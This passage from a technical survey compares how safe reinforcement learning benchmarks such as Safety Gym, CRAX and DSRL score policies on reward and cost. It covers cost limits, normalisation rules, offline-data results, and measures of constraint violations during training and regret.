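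Other suites use settings other than a robot arena. MetaDrive (2022) generates varied driving scenarios. HASARD (2025), by Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, uses a first-person shooter game and requires the agent to learn from images. SafeOR-Gym (2025) contains problems from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, where a constraint typically protects a capacity or stock level rather than a physical body. Tomilin and colleagues cite SafeOR-Gym, safe-control-gym and Safety-Gymnasium for the usual limit on expected discounted cost, so the same mathematical form covers quite different kinds of harm.

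### Where the limit of 25 came from

Safety Gym has no built-in cost limit, so Ray and colleagues chose one for their own experiments. They set it to 25 per 1,000-step episode, which allows a robot to be unsafe on 2.5% of its steps. They list the limit with the algorithm settings, such as network and batch sizes.

Later work adopted the number. *Safety-Gymnasium* gives 25 as the cost limit for every constrained algorithm it tests, and CRAX uses it as the default for all eight tasks. The episodes and the cost signals vary much more:

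| Suite | Domain | Cost signal | Limit | Longest episode (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Navigation, all 18 environments | 1 for any unsafe contact or entry | 25 | 1,000 |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Running (Velocity) | 1 above a speed limit | 25 | 1,000 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Circling inside boundaries | Leaving the safe zone | 25 | 250 to 1,000 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Running in a lane | Leaving the lane or speeding | 25 | 250 to 1,000 |
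| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Reaching goals | Touching obstacles | 10 (Ant: 25) | 250 to 1,000 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Gathering apples | Touching bombs | 0.2 | 250 to 1,000 |
| CRAX | Navigation (Goal, Push) | Depth inside hazards, plus contact | 25 | 1,000 (Goal), 2,000 (Push) |
| CRAX | Circling inside boundaries | Leaving the boundary, plus hazards | 25 | 1,000 |
| CRAX | Running (Velocity) | Constant amount above a speed limit | 25 | 2,000 |
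| CRAX | Walking under a ceiling (Height) | Height above the ceiling | 25 | 1,000 |
| CRAX | Walking between hazards (Pathway) | Squared depth of the feet, plus falls | 25 | 2,000 |
| CRAX | Walking on some feet (Lift) | Number of forbidden feet on the floor | 25 | 500 |
| CRAX | Reaching with an arm (Reach) | Number of hazards the arm overlaps | 25 | 200 |

Within CRAX alone, a limit of 25 allows ten times as much average cost per step in Reach (0.125) as in Push (0.0125). If each unsafe step costs 1, the same limit allows Point 0.2 seconds of simulated time in danger per episode and Ant 1.25 seconds, because the simulator advances the two robots by different amounts of time per step.

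Gronauer kept the limit of 25 in nine of his 16 environments and lowered it in the others. In the Gather tasks, the unconstrained agents averaged a cost of 0.5 to 1.0 per episode, so a limit of 25 would have had no effect. If touching a bomb incurs a cost of 1, his limit of 0.2 allows one bomb every five episodes. In its experiments, *GUARD* sets the target cost to zero for every constrained method because the stated aim is to avoid unsafe steps altogether.

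## Scoring a trained policy on reward and cost

A trained policy has an average return and an average episodic cost, but neither number is directly comparable across tasks. In CRAX, a return of 34 is close to the best result on the easiest Point Goal task, while good policies on Pathway get returns in the thousands. To rank algorithms across a whole suite, researchers therefore rescale both numbers and then choose a rule for combining them. The rules in use produce different rankings, and some reverse the order that others give.

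### Feasibility before return

Ray and colleagues rank any policy that meets the cost limit (a feasible policy) above any policy that does not, regardless of return. Between two feasible policies trained for the same number of environment steps, one *dominates* the other if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate (the average cost per step over all of training) and is no worse on the other measure.

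Often neither of two policies is better on both reward and cost. Over the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, PPO-Lagrangian earned 24% of unconstrained PPO's return on average. TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds the same kind of multiplier to an older trust-region method, earned 33%, but its cost rate was also higher, at 26.5% of PPO's compared with 24.5%. Choosing between them means deciding whether the extra return is worth the extra unsafe steps in training.

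These percentages come from a normalisation with PPO as the unit. For each environment, let $J_r^{\text{PPO}}$, $J_c^{\text{PPO}}$ and $\rho_c^{\text{PPO}}$ be the return, episodic cost and cost rate of PPO at the end of training. A policy with return $J_r$, cost $J_c$ and cost rate $\rho_c$ then has the normalised scores

$$\bar J_r=\frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}},\qquad \bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\,J_c-d)}{\max(\epsilon,\,J_c^{\text{PPO}}-d)},\qquad \bar\rho_c=\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\text{PPO}}},$$

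with $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ to prevent division by zero. The middle score is the *normalised violation*: the policy's excess cost as a fraction of PPO's. On OmniSafe's Point Goal figures (25.4 at a cost of 55.7 for PPO, 13.0 at 25.8 for PPO-Lagrangian) and with a limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian has a normalised return of 0.51 and a normalised violation of $0.8/30.7$, or 0.026.

To compare algorithms, Ray and colleagues average these scores over environments and training runs and apply the same rules to the averages. A violation is never negative, so a very low cost in one environment cannot cancel an excess in another. They require an average violation of zero, or "within noise of zero", so deciding whether an algorithm is feasible takes judgement. PPO-Lagrangian's average violation was 0.026, coincidentally the same as in the OmniSafe example, and they describe the Lagrangian methods as enforcing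 the limit "more-or-less reliably".

The normalised violation also depends on how far PPO exceeds the limit. If PPO's cost is 125 under a limit of 25, a policy with a cost of 30 has a normalised violation of 0.05. If PPO's cost is 26, the same policy has a violation of 5. If PPO meets the limit, as it does on the easiest Pathway task in CRAX, the denominator is $\epsilon$ and an excess of 1 becomes a violation of one million.

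Normalised return has a similar weakness on tasks where PPO learns badly. *Safety-Gymnasium* uses the same unit for return and reports a score of 5.30 on PointPush1 for RCPO, another Lagrangian method. In an average over tasks, that one result counts as much as matching PPO on five others.

Scores also depend on the choice of environments. Because training on all 18 takes a lot of compute, Ray and colleagues recommend a set of six for researchers with small budgets. CPO's average return was 0.78 over the 18 environments and 1.02 over the six, and it violated the cost limit on both sets.

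### Dividing cost by the limit

*Safety-Gymnasium* divides a policy's cost by the cost limit instead of comparing its excess with PPO's:

$$\bar J_c=\frac{J_c}{d}.$$

A policy is feasible if its normalised cost is at most 1, in every task and regardless of how PPO performs. The normalised cost also shows how much of its budget a feasible policy leaves unused. When it is averaged over tasks, however, unused budget in one task offsets a violation in another. The library's version of CPO had an average normalised cost of 0.90 over ten tasks, but it exceeded the limit in four of them, once by 75%.

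To compare its own implementations with older ones, the paper adds a single score, the average normalised return divided by the average normalised cost. PPO-Lagrangian scores 0.64 and CPO 0.56. CPO had the higher average return, 0.50 compared with 0.44, and both had an average cost below 1. If those averages described two policies on one task, CPO would be the better policy under the CMDP objective. PPO-Lagrangian scores higher because its average cost was lower (0.69), but a cost further below the limit doesn't make a policy better in a CMDP.

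The effect can be much larger. A policy with a normalised return of 0.1 and a normalised cost of 0.05 has a return-to-cost ratio of 2, while one with a return of 0.8 and a cost of 0.9 has a ratio of 0.89. Both are feasible, but the policy with the lower ratio has eight times the return.

The cost limit $d$ does not affect the ranking, because the ratio equals $d\,\bar J_r/J_c$ and changing the limit multiplies every policy's score by the same number. A positive ratio grows without bound as cost approaches zero, so a robot that barely moves can have an excellent score. When the return is negative, as it was for several algorithms on CarButton1, a higher cost improves the score. For example, a return of −0.1 gives a ratio of −0.2 at a cost of 0.5 and −0.05 at a cost of 2.

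The ratio of return to cost is an odd way to reward a policy for staying well below the limit, because halving the cost always raises the score as much as doubling the return. A reduction from 2 unsafe steps to 1 therefore counts as much as a reduction from 200 to 100. Rewarding such a policy has some merit, but a designer who wants fewer unsafe steps than the limit allows would do better to lower the limit.

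### Counting wins

Tomilin and colleagues summarise their CRAX results with two measures. An algorithm *wins* a task if it has the highest return among the algorithms with an average cost below 25. Its *safe percentage* is the share of tasks in which its cost is below 25. Over 24 tasks (eight types at three levels), P3O won the most, with eight, and was safe in 71%. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96% but won only two.

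Neither count needs a reference score such as PPO's, and a single extreme result cannot dominate either one, but both ignore the size of every difference. On the easiest Push task, FOCOPS had a return of 64.3 and the next best safe algorithm 26.6. On the easiest Pathway task, P3O had a return of 9,137 and the next best safe algorithm 9,095, which is less than half a percent lower. Each result counts as one win. Another of P3O's eight wins came from the hardest Lift task, where its return was 0.1 and the other safe algorithms' was 0.0. Unconstrained PPO had a return of 15.6 there, so none of the safe algorithms had learned anything useful.

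The cut-off at 25 is equally abrupt. On the easiest Point Goal task, FOCOPS earned 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 and PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. PPO-Lagrangian wins because only its cost is below 25, but the difference of 0.2 is well within the variation between training runs. Under the softer test in Safety Gym, both would probably count as feasible and FOCOPS would have the higher return.

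A win also depends on which other algorithms are compared. PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier earned 34.0 on the same task at the same cost of 24.9, so it would have won if PPO-Lagrangian had not been included. Two similar algorithms can therefore take wins from each other, while a very different one gets all the wins on the tasks that suit it. Plain PPO can also win where the limit is not binding, and it did so twice.

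### Three policies under each rule

Suppose that PPO earns 30 on some task at a cost of 125, and that the limit is 25. Three other algorithms give these results:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 3 | 24 | 30 |
| Episodic cost | 1.25 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| Return divided by PPO's | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Cost divided by the limit | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Normalised violation | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Cost rate in training | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

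Another rule, the *interquartile mean*, needs the results of individual training runs. It leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommended it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) because reinforcement learning papers often have few runs, and a single outlier can greatly change an ordinary mean. Suppose each column summarizes eight runs. A's runs all had the same results, and so did B's. C earned a reward of 30 in every run, but its cost was 20 in six runs and 50 in the other two, so its mean cost is 27.5.

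| Rule | Order |
|---|---|
| Feasibility, then dominance (Safety Gym) | A and B unranked, then C |
| Return divided by cost | A (2.00), C (0.91), B (0.89) |
| Wins (CRAX) | B, then A and C level |
| Safe percentage (CRAX) | A and B level, then C |
| Feasibility by interquartile mean, then return | C, B, A |

Under the CMDP objective, the best policy is B, which has the highest return of the feasible policies. Only the count of wins ranks B alone in first place. The ratio ranks B last, behind a policy that breaks the limit. Safety Gym's rule does not rank A and B against each other, because A had a lower cost rate in training. If a violation of 0.025 is treated as noise, as a violation of that size was for PPO-Lagrangian, C also counts as feasible and no policy dominates any other.

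C comes first in the last row because the interquartile mean removes its two worst runs and lowers its cost to 20. Limiting the influence of outliers makes sense for return, but a safety engineer most wants to know about the outliers in cost, and an average that drops them can make an unreliable method look feasible. Tomilin and colleagues use ordinary means with confidence intervals for both return and cost.

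The winner also depends on the limit. If we keep the same policies and lower the limit to 20, only A is feasible, so it wins. At a limit of 25, B wins, and at 30, C wins. In a real comparison, we would retrain the algorithms for each limit. The order by ratio is the same at all three limits.

A *reward-cost plot* doesn't require choosing a scoring rule. Each policy is a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis, and a vertical line marks the cost limit. The best policy is the highest point on or to the left of the line. A reader with a stricter limit can move the line to find the best policy under it, and a result that narrowly exceeds the limit, such as FOCOPS's 25.1, appears just to the right of the line. Each plot covers only one task, so a suite of 24 tasks needs 24 plots or an average across tasks.

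### Scoring policies learned from recorded data

An offline learning algorithm never acts in the environment while it trains, so it incurs no training cost and cost rate does not apply. Offline algorithms are instead compared on the return and cost of the final policy when it is run. Offline learning is difficult because the algorithm has to predict the consequences of actions that may not appear in its data, without being able to try them.

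*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, the main benchmark for this setting. It contains 38 datasets, one per task, with more than 75,000 recorded episodes in total. Safety-Gymnasium supplies 21 of the tasks and Bullet-Safety-Gym supplies eight. The other nine come from the driving simulator MetaDrive and combine three levels of road difficulty with three traffic densities. In these nine, the vehicle incurs costs for collisions, leaving the road and speeding.

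To make the robot datasets, Liu and colleagues trained several constrained algorithms, including CPO, FOCOPS and PID Lagrangian methods, while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, which produced episodes with behaviour ranging from overly cautious to reckless. For MetaDrive, they varied how aggressively a rule-based driver drove. They then plotted every episode by reward and cost and removed some from the crowded regions so that no one style of behaviour dominates the data.

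In the plots for the velocity and Bullet tasks, the highest return at each cost rises steadily with cost, so the data contain tempting episodes that get a higher return by exceeding the cost limit. The pattern is much weaker in Goal, Button and Push, because some random layouts leave a clear path to the goal and a robot can get a high return there at zero cost. The trade-off reappears when one averages each policy's return and cost over many layouts.

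#### Normalisation and evaluation

For return, DSRL uses the best and worst episodes in the data as its scale:

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}},\qquad C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C_\pi+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon}.$$

Here $R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ are the policy's average return and cost, $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task, $\kappa$ is the cost limit, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that allows $\kappa$ to be zero. The published formula for return also multiplies by 100, but the results tables use a scale from 0 to 1. The cost score is the same as in Safety-Gymnasium, apart from $\epsilon$.

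This scale for return does not depend on how well PPO learns. But the best recorded episode may have a cost far above the limit, so feasible policies may be unable to reach a score of 1. Subtracting the minimum also changes proportions. If the recorded returns range from 5 to 25, policies with returns of 10 and 20 score 0.25 and 0.75, so twice the return gives three times the score. Dividing this score by cost would make even less sense than dividing a PPO-normalized return by cost.

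Liu and colleagues list four criteria, in order of importance: compliance with the cost limit, return, generalisation from imperfect data, and resistance to outliers. Their main tables cover compliance and return. They test each algorithm on each dataset at three cost limits, with three seeds per limit and 20 episodes per trained policy, and report the average over all limits, seeds and episodes.

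#### Main results

The simplest methods use behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions. BC-All copies from every episode, and BC-Safe only from those within the cost limit. CDT, the Constrained Decision Transformer, is a sequence model that chooses actions to match a target return and a target cost. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a Lagrange multiplier to existing offline methods, and CPQ penalises actions that are unsafe or missing from the data. COptiDICE searches for the best distribution of states and actions within the limit, much as the linear program for a small CMDP does.

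The averages over all tasks in each suite were as follows, with normalised return before normalised cost:

| Algorithm | Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | MetaDrive (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
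| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |

BC-Safe, which simply imitates safe trajectories, is the only algorithm with an average cost below the limit of 1 in all three suites. CDT had considerably higher returns but slightly exceeded the limit in two suites. Their ranking depends on the scoring rule. In Safety-Gymnasium, BC-Safe ranks first if feasibility matters most, but CDT has the higher ratio of return to cost (0.51 compared with 0.45).

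The average costs make BC-Safe and CDT look more consistent than they were. Liu and colleagues write that BC-Safe stayed within the limit on all tasks, but their full table shows that it exceeded the limit on seven of the 38. Its average of 0.58 in MetaDrive includes a cost of 3.25 on one task with hard roads and sparse traffic. CDT averaged 1.06 across the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks but exceeded the limit on 12 of them.

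The methods built on Q-learning (BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and CPQ) were unsafe on some tasks and too cautious on others. CPQ had a cost of 12.5 times the limit on CarButton2, but in MetaDrive it had almost no cost and a return below the worst recorded episode. Liu and colleagues trace this to errors in the predicted cost. A small bias in predicted return rarely changes which action looks best, but slightly underestimating cost can remove the safety penalty altogether, and slightly overestimating it can make every useful action appear to exceed the limit. Offline, the algorithm has no measured cost with which to correct the error.

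Task design also affected the results. Many of the algorithms that stayed within the limit on the Bullet version of the Circle task failed on the Safety-Gymnasium version, although the two tasks are defined almost identically. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer episodes and shorter time steps in Safety-Gymnasium make learning harder.

#### Changing the data

DSRL includes filters that alter a dataset, and the same settings always give the same training episodes. The scale for return stays fixed even when a filter removes the best or worst episode.

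A density filter reduces the number of episodes. For most algorithms, cost fell as the amount of data grew. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were especially sensitive to this, while CDT still performed well on sparse data.

A second kind of filter discards episodes from one region of the reward-cost plot. Removing the high-return episodes from the low-cost half leaves a "tempting" dataset, in which only high-cost episodes have high returns. In the Bullet tasks, algorithms trained on such data usually produced policies with high returns and high costs. Removing the high-return episodes from the high-cost half tended to make the policies safer.

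The noise filter relabels up to 10% of the high-cost episodes with a low cost and a high return, to imitate recordings in which bad driving happened to go well. With this filter applied, CPQ's return fell sharply on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and its cost rose. A score on the unfiltered data would not have revealed this weakness, which matters because real logs contain recording errors and unsafe behavior that ended well by luck.

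### Testing at several limits

Testing at a single cost limit measures one point on the trade-off between return and cost. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on CRAX at limits of 15, 25 and 35. It adapted to each limit, but lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return by substantially more than raising it to 35 increased it. This is expected in theory, because the best achievable return is a concave function of the limit. A comparison at 25 may therefore be a poor guide to one at 15, where mistakes lose more return.

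Liu and colleagues use limits of 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two suites. They then average the normalised costs, which can hide a violation of a single limit. Suppose a method has costs of 15, 18 and 20 at limits of 10, 20 and 40. The normalised costs are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.5, with an average of 0.97. The table would mark the method as safe, although it exceeded the strictest limit by 50%.

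A method can even pass without responding to the limit at all. If its cost is always $C$, the average is

$$\frac{C}{3}\Big(\frac1{10}+\frac1{20}+\frac1{40}\Big)\approx 0.058\,C,$$

which stays below 1 for any cost up to about 17. With limits of 20, 40 and 80, the corresponding cost is about 34. Averaging the excess, as in Safety Gym's violation score, would expose both cases, because a cost below one limit could no longer make up for a cost above another. Separate results for each limit would be better still, since they would show whether the method used the extra budget when the limit rose.

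### One benchmark, different limits

Later papers kept DSRL's datasets and column headings but changed the limits. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use a single limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive. They state these values, which they take from an earlier method, FISOR, but they also say that they follow the standard DSRL evaluation protocol. A reader who skips the set-up could easily make the mistake of comparing their table directly with the original one.

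The change multiplies the normalised cost by 3.4 in all three suites for a policy whose behaviour does not depend on the limit. BC-All is such a policy because it copies every episode regardless of the limit. On the Ant velocity task, its normalised cost is 3.72 in the table by Liu and colleagues and 12.19 in the one by Keswani and colleagues. These scores correspond to actual costs of about 128 and 122 per episode, so the policy's behaviour was almost the same in both.

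BC-All's verdict on CarGoal1 also changes, from safe (a cost of 0.33) to unsafe (1.54). CDT's cost rises from 1.60 to 7.05 on CarButton1, and from 1.04 to 2.09 on average over the eight Bullet tasks. CDT can adapt to a cost limit, so its behaviour may have changed too. The newer figures also come from new training runs. The published scores alone are not enough to tell how much each of these causes contributed.

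Comparisons within the newer table are more reliable, since every method there is held to the same limits. FISOR and FOCAL, the method that Keswani and colleagues propose, are the only ones with an average cost within the limit on all 26 tasks. Both try to identify the states from which an agent can avoid every future violation, seek reward in those states, and try to reduce violations in the others. A tight limit favors methods that aim for no violations. On CarGoal2, FOCAL had a return of 0.21 at an actual cost of 6.5, and CDT had 0.45 at 60.5. With a limit of 10, only FOCAL is feasible. At 80, the loosest limit in the original benchmark, both would be feasible and CDT would have more than twice the return.

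Even FOCAL's pass on CarGoal2 holds only on average. Its normalised cost there has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.10 over three training runs. Since costs cannot be negative, one of the three trained policies must have had a cost of about 1.9, nearly twice the limit, while the other two had costs close to zero.

A reader can recover actual costs from the table by Keswani and colleagues by multiplying by the limit, and can then compare them with a different limit. The original DSRL table does not allow this because each entry combines results from three limits, and if a method adapts to the limit, the reader cannot recover its cost at any one of them.

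## Counting violations during training

A score for the final policy excludes violations by the earlier policies the robot followed during training. When Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car robots in Safety Gym, each run lasted 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and the algorithm updated the policy about 330 times. Even a run that kept its average cost exactly at the limit of 25 per episode would include 250,000 unsafe steps.

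Before Safety Gym, researchers had no agreed way to compare methods by their safety violations during training. Some looked at plots of cost and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes, while others counted how often the agent entered an undesired state. Ray and colleagues favour counting, and they want the count to cover everything the agent did while learning rather than its behaviour in separate test episodes.

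### Cost rate

The cost rate measures violations during training as the average cost per step. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost limit of 25 per episode corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025.

Ray and colleagues call this choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and give three reasons for it. A lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. The rate also includes costs below the limit, which they think is right because equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk. Finally, dividing by the number of steps makes runs of different lengths comparable. Across the 18 Safety Gym environments, CPO's cost rate averaged 65% of unconstrained PPO's, compared with 25% for PPO-Lagrangian, even though CPO, unlike PPO-Lagrangian, is designed to keep every intermediate policy within the limit.

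Ray and colleagues concede that the cost rate has two weaknesses. First, a much longer run can average away a bad start. Suppose the first 1,000 episodes cost 200 each and all later ones cost 20. The cost rate falls from 0.065 after 4,000 episodes to 0.029 after 20,000, although the total cost more than doubles. Second, a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and they agree that the unstable run is clearly worse.

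### Counting only the excess

In a run that holds its episodic cost at 25, the excess cost is always zero. If another run alternates between policies that cost 0 and policies that cost 50, its cost rate is also 0.025, but its excess averages 12.5 per episode. Tomilin and colleagues measure this in CRAX with the *cumulative violation*:

$$\mathrm{CumViol}=\frac{1}{dN}\int_0^{N}\max\big(\hat J_c(t)-d,\;0\big)\,dt,$$

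where $N$ is the length of training in steps and $\hat J_c(t)$ is the policy's measured episodic cost after $t$ steps. It is the average excess as a fraction of the limit, so the steady run scores 0 and the alternating one 0.5.

The table includes two more runs. One has a cost of 5 per episode throughout training, and the other has a cost of 205 per episode for the first tenth of training and 5 after that.

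| | Always 25 | 0 and 50 in turn | Always 5 | 205, then 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rate | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Average excess | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 18 |
| Cumulative violation | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Share of training above the limit | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Largest excess | 0 | 25 | 0 | 180 |

Cumulative violation separates the three runs that have the same cost rate, but it is the same for the run with a constant cost of 25 and the run with a constant cost of 5, although the first has five times as many unsafe steps. Cumulative violation is the better measure if costs up to 25 are acceptable, because then only the excess matters. The cost rate is closer to the harm done if every unsafe step is a small accident and 25 is just a customary limit. A comparison can easily report both.

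The excess also depends on how many episodes go into each measurement. If the cost alternated between 0 and 50 from one *episode* to the next, an average over 30 episodes would always be 25 and the cumulative violation would be zero. Noise, however, increases the measured violation. If a policy's true cost is 25 but the measurements are 20 or 30 with equal probability, the average excess is 2.5 and the cumulative violation is 0.1. Methods that use their whole budget therefore score slightly worse than they should.

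### Fast learning and overshoot in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues pair this measure with *reward efficiency*, the average return over training divided by the best final return that any of the compared constrained methods reached on the task. A method whose return climbs steadily from zero to that level in the first half of training and stays there scores 0.75. A method that earns nothing in the first half and makes the same climb in the second scores 0.25, although both reach the same final return. Because the score is relative, adding a method with a higher final return than the current best lowers the scores of the others.

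They computed both measures for four methods on the easiest level of the eight CRAX tasks, with ten seeds each. P3O had the highest average efficiency, 0.59, and learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five tasks. PPO-Lagrangian averaged 0.51 and the version with PID control 0.48. P3O also had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle and the two tasks where no method exceeded the limit. On Humanoid Velocity, its average excess was larger than the limit. Their version of P3O raises its penalty weight step by step while the policy exceeds the limit, so a slow rise may explain the violations.

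On that task, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the limit during training, though all of them met it at the end. FOCOPS is a poor example of safe learning because it barely learned the task, and a humanoid that hardly runs is unlikely to exceed a speed limit. On the Push and Circle tasks, every method exceeded the limit noticeably. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the agent having to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them.

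Wherever either Lagrangian method exceeded the limit, the PID version exceeded it by less, as its designers intended, although the two ended training with similar results. *Safety-Gymnasium* reports the same pattern on 46 single-agent tasks. It sorts the episodic costs recorded during training into bands from "Strongly Unsafe" to "Strongly Safe" and compares the share in each. PPO-Lagrangian had a larger share in both extreme bands than CPO, whose costs stayed closer to the limit. Adding PID control reduced the "Strongly Unsafe" share and kept rewards close to PPO-Lagrangian's. The shares do not show when the violations happened, so a run that was dangerous only at the start can look the same as one that became dangerous at the end.

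Results for P3O are less consistent. OmniSafe's *Case Study* reports the largest violation and the share of costs below the limit during training, on four tasks with runs of 10 million steps. P3O earned slightly less reward than PPO-Lagrangian there, and its costs exceeded the limit less often. The tasks, code and training length all differ from those in CRAX, and any of them could explain the reversal. The OmniSafe plots also omit data points beyond three standard deviations, which is odd because one of the two measures is the largest violation.

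### How long a violation lasts

None of these measures distinguishes ten separate unsafe steps from ten in a row. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that the second case is worse. An agent that briefly touches the edge of a hazard learns where the edge is, whereas one that stays inside learns less and may do more damage. Their measure is the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC):

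1. Choose a part of training, such as the first third.
2. For each episode in it, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide by the length of the episode.
3. For each batch of episodes collected between policy updates, keep the largest of these fractions.
4. If the worst cases matter most, keep only the highest values, for example the top tenth.
5. Average what remains.

They tested five algorithms with three seeds each, on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on Circle2D, a simple task of their own. In Circle2D, the agent gets more reward the closer it is to the centre of a circle, but most of the circle is unsafe. The agent starts on the right, and the best safe spot is in a corridor on the left. An episode lasts 50 steps and the cost limit is 5.

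At the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, a method that limits the conditional value at risk of cost, both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 (10 unsafe steps in a row) and WCSAC's was 0.50 (25 steps). Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. But CPO's final policy was less safe, with an average cost of 8.3, which is above the limit, while the average cost of WCSAC's was close to zero.

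The comparison is also biased against CPO, because the third step takes the largest value in a batch, and CPO collected ten episodes per batch while WCSAC collected one. If an agent spends half an episode in danger once in every 100 episodes and is otherwise safe, single-episode batches give an EMCC of 0.05, because one value in ten among the top tenth is 0.5 and the rest are zero. Batches of ten give about 0.48, because nearly all of the top tenth contain a bad episode. CPO still scored lower despite this disadvantage, but comparisons between methods with different batch sizes are unreliable in general.

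An agent can also have a low EMCC when it no longer avoids unsafe states. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest values in the later stages of Circle2D's three harder levels because it had learned to drive straight through the unsafe region by the shortest path. At the two hardest levels, the crossing took about 9 of the 50 steps in every episode, a fraction of 0.18. Eckel and colleagues recognise this problem and advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve, which stayed above the limit in this case.

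Dividing by episode length is meant to handle tasks where an episode can end early. In the Hopper velocity task, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower episodic cost than a rival method early in training, partly because its one-legged robot fell over sooner. TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76. But the division can also mislead by making a short violation score worse than a long one. A robot that speeds for 9 steps and falls on the tenth scores 0.9, while one that speeds for 300 consecutive steps out of 1,000 scores 0.3.

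### Regret with and without cancellation

Theorists studied the difference between total and excess cost before CRAX measured it. They call the accumulated shortfall of a learning agent its *regret*. If the agent plays policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ for one episode each, there are two ways to add up its violations:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big),\qquad \mathrm{Reg}_+(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d,\;0\big).$$

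*Signed* regret lets episodes below the cost limit offset those above it, while *positive-part* regret counts only the amounts above the limit. If all episodes have equal length, the cost rate gives the same information as signed regret, and cumulative violation is the positive-part regret divided by $dK$, where $d$ is the limit and $K$ is the number of episodes. With a limit of 25, alternating between episode costs of 0 and 50 gives a signed regret of zero and a positive-part regret of $12.5K$.

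Regret in reward can cancel in the same way, because an unsafe policy may earn more than the best safe one. Suppose the warehouse robot follows "always fast" in 20 of every 55 episodes and "always slow" in the other 35. Its signed regret is zero for both reward and cost, but its positive-part regret over those 55 episodes is 700 for cost and about 76 for reward. A robot that tosses a weighted coin before every trip makes the same share of fast trips in the long run, but its positive-part regret is zero because its policy in every episode has an *expected* cost of 25. Some of its individual trips still cost 60.

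Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, analysed both kinds of regret for agents that start without knowing the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. Their first two algorithms solve a linear program before each episode, using estimates that are more optimistic where data are scarce. They bounded the positive-part regret of these algorithms by a multiple of $\sqrt K$. Quadrupling the number of episodes only doubles this bound, so the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero. Their other two algorithms use a Lagrange multiplier, which requires less computation, but they could bound only the signed regret of these. They left open whether a Lagrangian method could do better.

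The obstacle is that the multiplier tends to overshoot and oscillate. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that this oscillation keeps the individual policies from being even approximately feasible, although their average converges. The paper gave an early bound without cancellation, but its algorithm required a lot of computation.

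Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, gave the first efficient algorithm of the kind Efroni and colleagues had asked for, one that updates the policy and the multiplier together. They add a small bonus for randomness to the policy's objective and let the multiplier decay slightly at every update:

$$\lambda\leftarrow(1-\eta\tau)\,\lambda+\eta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big),$$

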